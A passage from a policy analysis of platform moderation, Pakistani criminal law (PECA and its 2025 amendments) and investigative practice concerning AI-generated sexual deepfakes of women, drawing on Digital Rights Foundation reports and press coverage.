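Meta says it can't reliably check whether a third party speaks for the person in an image, and that people could make false claims against consensual content. Connected accounts would address much of this concern, because each user would choose her representatives in advance. But they would not have helped the woman in the Instagram video once she had closed her account. For such cases, some Board members would let other users who recognise the person report the image, though Meta's objection to third-party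 reports is much stronger there.

Relatives, friends and colleagues made about a sixth of complaints to the helpline in 2025, so some form of third-party reporting is clearly needed. But relatives can also be a danger. A brother who controls his sister's phone could name himself as her connected account and report pictures she wants to keep online.

DRF wants Meta to stop distributing a reported post while reviewers examine it. This would make false reports more damaging, since they would take effect at once. DRF knows the harm that wrongful restrictions can do. Sarwar and colleagues report that freelance journalists in Balochistan and Sindh told its helpline in 2025 that unexplained restrictions on their accounts had hurt their income. Suspending distribution is therefore reasonable only if Meta also provides the rapid human review that DRF wants.

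DRF asked for hashing, which gives an image a digital fingerprint so that software can find copies of it. Meta already supports StopNCII, a service that lets adults create fingerprints of their intimate images for participating platforms to match. The privacy objection applies to facial recognition, which DRF did not explicitly request. The Oversight Board considered letting users opt in to a system that would search for their faces in possible fakes, but rejected the idea because facial recognition carries risks of surveillance and bias, especially for marginalised groups.

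Hashing is safer for privacy than face matching but can miss more fakes. A woman can't fingerprint a fake she has never seen, and a new fake made from the same photograph will have a different fingerprint. Afzaal and Tariq made a similar criticism of Meta's image banks in 2024. Face matching might catch the new fake, but Meta would have to scan other people's faces to find hers. The Board's caution seems justified, although it leaves victims to deal with each new fake.

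### Local knowledge and equal protection

In a 2026 comment, DRF opposed region-specific rules for AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery because women face it everywhere, and women at risk of honour violence also live in Europe. Yet in its annual report from the same year, DRF asked platforms for "regionally informed" moderation. In 2024, Afzaal and Tariq also wanted Meta to give deepfakes more weight in countries where the danger is greater.

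These requests are compatible if the rule is the same everywhere and local knowledge helps reviewers apply it. A reviewer who understands Urdu and Pakistani slang is more likely to notice that a caption turns an ordinary photograph into a sexual accusation. Meta could also review reports from high-risk places first without changing what it removes.

The harder cases are pictures that seem harmless in one place but are dangerous in another. The Oversight Board mentions an 18-year-old woman in Pakistan's Kohistan region whose father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. If Meta removed such pictures only in Pakistan, a Pakistani woman in Britain would have less protection, but removing them everywhere would delete many harmless edits.

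Meta could instead consider the danger to the woman, wherever she lives. It already has a rule against unwanted manipulated images, including non-sexual ones, but relies on the person shown to report them. In June 2026 the Oversight Board endorsed experts' advice to judge harm in its cultural context, and those experts had warned about fakes that merely show a woman in public with men. But the Board's new recommendations concern intimate imagery and sexualised impersonation, so Meta could adopt all of them and still leave a picture like the one from Kohistan online until the woman herself reported it.

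## What Dad and DRF ask of Pakistan's law and investigators

When a platform leaves a fake online, the woman depicted can turn to the criminal law. Pakistan's main law on online offences is the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 (PECA), which the NCCIA enforces. PECA is older than today's image generators, but it covers many sexual deepfakes. DRF mostly asks the government to handle complaints better. The recommendations to policymakers in its 2025 annual report do not include a new deepfake offence.

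### Which offences cover a deepfake

Section 21 of *The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, 2016* makes it a crime to publicly display or transmit an image that puts a photograph of someone's face over a sexually explicit picture or video. The offender must act intentionally and aim to harm a person or their reputation, take revenge, create hatred or blackmail someone. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of five million rupees. A face swap that a man posts to shame his former girlfriend fits this description.

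The law fits newer methods less well. A nudification app may keep a woman's face and replace her body, which a court could reasonably treat as superimposing her face on a sexual image. But if an AI model generates the whole picture, the picture contains no photograph of her face. Section 21 separately covers a photograph or video of a person in "sexually explicit conduct", but a generated picture is arguably not a photograph, and standing naked is arguably not conduct. A judge may still read the section broadly, since Parliament plainly meant to stop people from humiliating women with fake sexual images.

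Section 21's requirement about the offender's purpose may leave another gap. KPCERC's *Offences against Modesty of a Natural Person and Minor*, a page on a provincial government website, presents this requirement as applying to every part of the section. A blackmailer clearly meets it, but a stranger who posts sexual fakes to earn money from viewers could argue that he didn't mean to harm anyone.

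The word "publicly" may also exclude a lot of abuse. Dawn's *From fake profiles to deepfake porn* (2025) describes a marketing professional in Karachi whose former boyfriend doctored pictures of the two of them hugging and sent them to her fiancé, and the engagement ended. A court might not call that public, because he sent the pictures to only one person.

The law is even harder to apply to threats. Digital rights activist Usama Khilji told Dawn that threats to create a deepfake "don't fall neatly into any section". Section 21 covers intimidating someone with a sexually explicit image, but a man who privately threatens to make one has not yet displayed anything.

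Two other offences may fill some of these gaps. Section 20 covers publicly spreading information that the offender knows is false and that intimidates a person or harms their reputation or privacy. It doesn't require nudity, so it could apply to a fake of a woman kissing a man, but someone who shares the fake believing it is real would not be guilty. Section 24, on cyberstalking, covers photographing or filming someone and distributing the result without consent, in a way that causes harm, in order to coerce, intimidate or harass. The distribution doesn't have to be public. Both offences carry up to three years in prison.

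The law protects children more clearly than adults. The 2016 Act already banned "realistic images" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct and made it a crime to possess them without lawful justification. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Criminal Laws (Amendment) Act, 2023* (2023) added a definition of child sexual abuse content that covers real or simulated conduct, whatever the means of depicting it. Lawmakers have thus shown that they can write an offence that applies however an image was made, but they have not done so for adults.

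### What the 2025 amendments changed

On 23 January 2025 the National Assembly passed a bill to amend PECA, and the president signed it on 29 January. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) provided for the NCCIA to replace the cybercrime wing of the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) and take over the wing's staff and cases.

The amendments allow investigators to arrest a suspect under section 20 without a warrant and remove the suspect's automatic right to bail. Both rules already applied to section 21, so the change does little for women shown in sexually explicit fakes. It could help women shown in fakes without nudity, but it also exposes anyone accused of spreading a damaging falsehood, including reporters, to immediate arrest.

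The new definition of a complainant also has both a benefit and a risk. It includes anyone with substantial reasons to believe that an offence has occurred, so a friend or teacher can complain when a woman is too afraid to do so. A politician's supporters can also complain about a journalist.

Most of the other changes concern speech in general. A new section 26A sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for spreading false information that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The amendments also provide for a Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority that can order posts removed and block an entire platform that does not comply. Until the government sets it up, the existing telecommunications regulator keeps its powers. Daily Pakistan's *After NCCIA, Pakistan moves to tighten Social Media Control* (2026) reported a move towards a new regulator in late October 2026,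 21 months after the law provided for one.

### Proposals for a deepfake law

Pakistan does not appear to have a federal law specifically about deepfakes as of December 2026. Politicians and officials have proposed several narrower measures.

A bill in Punjab would treat performers' digital identity as their property and require written consent for AI content that uses their image or voice, according to ARY News' *AI voice, face cloning ban in This province of Pakistan*. It might help the actor whose brother threatened to kill her over a fake kiss, if it became law and applied where she lives. The bill covers only artists, so it would not protect a student or an office worker.

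The Express Tribune's *ECP proposes 12 amendments to regulate AI, curb misuse in elections* (2026) reported in October that the Election Commission has drafted rules against deceptive deepfakes. The 2024 election showed the need for these rules, but most blackmail is unrelated to elections.

The information minister, Attaullah Tarar, has proposed mandatory labels on AI-generated content (Ahmed 2026, *Attaullah Tarar Proposes National Cybersecurity Council, Mandatory AI Content Labelling*). Labels might reduce political deception, but DRF has already argued to the Oversight Board that a fake picture can put a woman in danger even when everyone knows it is fake.

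In May 2026 the National Assembly also voted for heavier penalties for distributing obscene material, according to The News' *NA passes bill to toughen penalties for ‘obscenity, vulgarity’* (2026). Obscenity is a poor substitute for consent as the basis of an offence because it concerns what a picture shows, not whether the person in it agreed. A woman who had privately sent an intimate picture might therefore fear that reporting its misuse would get her into trouble too.

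### How a complaint reaches court, or fails to

A woman can start her complaint on the NCCIA's website. Sarwar and colleagues report that the online system is often unresponsive, and that when the agency does reply, it requires her to visit an office to verify the complaint. The agency has offices in only 15 cities. In 2025, 892 of the complaints to the helpline (30%) came from Pakistani cities without an NCCIA office.

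Besides the distance, a woman may need a male relative's permission or company to travel, and he may be the person she wants to hide the picture from. One woman told Dawn that she endured five years of obscene fake profiles before telling her husband, who refused to go to the FIA because he thought involving the police would make matters worse.

DRF's figures on distance conflict. DRF says only 51% of cyber harassment complaints came from cities with an NCCIA office, but its table of cities puts 1,942 of all 3,012 complaints, or 64%, in those cities. Only 2,586 of the complaints concerned harassment, but that can't explain the gap. Even if all 426 other complaints came from cities with offices, 1,516 harassment complaints, or 59%, would have come from them too, so at least one of DRF's figures is wrong. The count of 892 is probably safer to use than the 51%, because the city table adds up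 to the year's total.

Sarwar and colleagues also write that recent amendments allow local police to handle cybercrime cases in cities without an NCCIA office, which would solve much of the travel problem. The text of the 2025 Act does not support this claim. Only authorised NCCIA officers may investigate PECA offences, although the government may form joint teams with other agencies. A woman who relies on DRF's statement could go to her local police station and be turned away.

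The helpline referred about 2,040 harassment complaints, or 79% of the total, to the NCCIA in 2025. A referral means an analyst advised the caller to go there, and DRF doesn't publish how many did. Its legal team assisted 68 survivors that year and made 30 visits to courts and NCCIA offices, so most people who pursued a complaint probably did so without a DRF lawyer.

Those who reach an office may wait a long time. The married woman whose blackmailer posted her pictures told DRF that the agency made her wait 15 days for an appointment and another 15 for a follow-up. She sometimes waited all day before learning that the officers were on leave. Other people in the waiting room said they had been coming for two years. The blackmailer deleted the pictures only after her lawyer threatened him with legal action, and he kept threatening her family.

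If officers open an inquiry, they can question the suspect and examine his devices. They did both for a Pakistani woman in Britain who had lent money to a man she met online and then received threats when she asked for it back. She complained through the channels for Pakistanis overseas and appointed a representative in Pakistan. The NCCIA summoned the man, seized his phone and froze his bank account. The agency can therefore act decisively, at least when it knows who the suspect is, but the woman still struggled to get updates and the threats continued.

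Anonymous abuse is much harder to investigate. The journalist whose photographs kept resurfacing on fake accounts first complained in 2021. Investigators closed the case after nearly a year because they could not trace the accounts' internet addresses. She blames the NCCIA, but the FIA's cybercrime wing handled such cases at the time. The new agency inherited the wing's staff and equipment, so creating it would not alone have fixed the problem.

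Forensic work can also stall when the suspects are known. The television presenter Mona Alam told Dawn that people had circulated a sexual video of another woman under her name. The FIA arrested the first people to spread it and seized their phones. She says the agency abandoned the case with forensic work still pending, after the government removed the FIA's head in February 2025. By then, accounts in Dubai and India were spreading the video to much larger audiences.

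Few cybercrime complaints in Pakistan end in court. People made about 135,000 in 2024, and investigators brought 826 prosecutions, about six per thousand complaints. Dawn reports 92 convictions against 1,375 cases in 2023. These figures include fraud and other crimes, and a case that opens in one year may end in another, so they don't give the odds for a woman who reports a deepfake, though her odds could be several times better than average and still be poor.

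### What DRF asks investigators to change

Sarwar and colleagues make 11 recommendations for law enforcement and six for policymakers. The table covers those most relevant to image abuse.

| DRF's request | Problem it addresses | Particular value for deepfake cases |
|---|---|---|
| Remote identity checks | Long journeys to an office | Little, but they would help most complainants |
| Case tracking and time limits for replies | Investigators who don't answer | Some, because a fake spreads while she waits |
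| A dedicated cyber harassment unit | Officers without suitable training | Some, if its staff learn how people make and share fakes |
| More female officers | Complainants' fear of judgement | High, because a complainant may have to show officers a sexual image |
| Better forensics | Anonymous accounts and unexamined phones | High |
| Secure, confidential case files | Leaks of complainants' details | High, because the file may contain the fake itself |
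| A route for minors through any trusted adult | Children who can't tell their parents | High, because the law on AI images of children is already clear |
| A data protection law | Misuse of personal data by companies and the state | Uncertain |

Forensic capacity would probably help victims of deepfakes the most. Investigators need to find out who posted an image, but they rarely need sophisticated software to establish that it is fake, since section 21 also covers real sexual images. Identifying the poster often requires records from a foreign company, so DRF also wants each NCCIA branch to have officers trained in international law. Those officers will still fail if the company refuses to hand over its records.

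Confidentiality matters almost as much. The journalist whose case investigators closed later reported on the subject, and told DRF she had obtained data showing that several women who complained under sections 20 and 21 had suffered privacy breaches. A woman who fears that officers will leak her picture may reasonably decide that reporting it is more dangerous than staying silent.

News about officers' behaviour can have the same effect. Daily Pakistan's *NCCIA was supposed to Stop Online Harassment* (2026) reported in November that an officer in Karachi had allegedly invited a woman to a late-night meeting at a nightclub. One allegation is weak evidence about the agency as a whole, but it helps to explain why DRF asks for female officers and a separate unit.

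The request about minors is becoming more urgent, as helpline complaints involving children rose from 124 in 2024 to 159 in 2025, and 115 of the 159 concerned girls. DRF wants a child to be able to report with the help of a cousin, teacher or school counsellor. The 2025 definition of a complainant already seems to allow this, so the NCCIA could probably change its practice without waiting for Parliament.

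Predatory loan apps collected photographs that blackmailers later used. A data protection law would help if it stopped apps from doing this, but it would do less against a former boyfriend who already has a woman's pictures on his phone, or against a nudification service based abroad.

### The dispute over stronger laws

Dad and DRF want offenders to face consequences, and so does Azma Bukhari, the Punjab information minister, who was herself the subject of a deepfake. Bukhari told Dawn that nothing would change until courts punished at least one offender as a test case. She wanted judges to show zero tolerance and warned against political favours for suspects, but she did not ask for a new offence in those remarks. DRF's demands for better forensics and faster investigations would make such a test case more likely.

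Dad and DRF disagree with the federal government over its powers to control speech. They oppose website blocking and broad offences that officials can use against journalists. Tarar defended the 2025 bill, saying it "will not harm but protect working journalists", according to Arab News' *‘Draconian law,’ says opposition party as Pakistan senate approves controversial cybercrime bill* (2025). He pointed out that print and broadcast media already had a complaints system and social media did not.

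The government has a serious argument for these powers. A criminal case takes months or years, while a fake can ruin a woman in a day. Under the amendments, anyone harmed by fake information can apply to the new regulator, which must decide within 24 hours whether to order its removal. Foreign platforms may ignore such orders, and the threat of being blocked gives them a reason to comply. DRF's own experience supports this point, since YouTube rejected many of its reports.

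Dad and DRF have the better case against the law as Parliament wrote it. The regulator may order the removal of material "against the ideology of Pakistan" and of "aspersions" against judges, the armed forces or members of parliament. An aspersion must be false and harmful, but the regulator would initially decide that. The government chooses the regulator's chairperson and five of its other eight members, and can issue binding policy directives. Acting alone, the chairperson can order content blocked, although the other members must approve the order within 48 hours. People can appeal to a tribunal, but the government appoints its members too.

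Press freedom groups raised similar objections. CPJ's *Free speech fears mount as Pakistan’s Senate approves bill criminalizing ‘false news’* (2025) highlighted the prison terms for spreading false news. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) urged the authorities to withdraw the bill and consult civil society. Sarwar and colleagues later blamed misuse of PECA for most of the growing threat to press freedom in Pakistan.

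Some legislators evidently share the concern. In July 2026 a Senate committee told the NCCIA not to act against newspapers under PECA, as Bilal (2026) reports in *Senators Block PECA Act to Be Used Against Newspapers*. But the instruction does not protect freelancers who publish on YouTube or Facebook, and many of the journalists who call the helpline are such freelancers.

A bad law could harm women journalists most because they are often targeted with sexual fakes and may also be prosecuted for their reporting. A woman who fears that the NCCIA will investigate her work is unlikely to give the agency her phone as evidence. Speech cases also take up officers' time, and the agency has little to spare.

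Blocking a whole platform would hurt victims in other ways. They would have more trouble finding the helpline, which most callers discover on social media, or even seeing and reporting a fake that relatives abroad could still watch.

Parliament could avoid much of this conflict by narrowly amending section 21 to ban making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual image of an identifiable adult without consent, whatever the technology or motive. That would close the main gaps for deepfake victims without giving officials any new power over political speech. The ban would still need exceptions, such as for people who give an image to the police as evidence.

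### How other countries handle removal

Several governments have set removal deadlines for platforms. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request. The British government announced plans for its own 48-hour limit in February 2026.

India's 2026 rules allow much less time, giving platforms three hours to remove unlawful content, including AI-generated material, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content*. Platforms must also use automated safeguards against non-consensual intimate imagery and impersonation. The definition of synthetic content excludes routine, good-faith editing, according to *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

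A three-hour limit could spare a woman days of exposure, but it leaves a platform little time to check whether a complaint is genuine. If the limit also covers political material, the platform's safest course is to delete whatever officials challenge. The American rule carries less of this risk because it covers only intimate images. Pakistan's 24-hour rule instead binds the regulator, and it applies to any fake information.

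Dad told Dawn she wanted quicker removal of synthetic media, and DRF asks platforms in its annual report to respond faster to high-risk reports. Neither request includes a specific time limit. A 48-hour limit on intimate images would fit both their demand for speed and their objection to broad censorship.

The European Union has agreed to ban AI systems for nudification, which targets the tool instead of individual posts. Dad told Dawn that anyone with a photograph and a free app can "manufacture a scandal", and a ban addresses that problem more directly. It could make such apps harder to find, and it would spare women from having to discover and report each picture. But it can't remove software people have already downloaded, and it would help women in Pakistan only if companies also withdrew their apps outside Europe.
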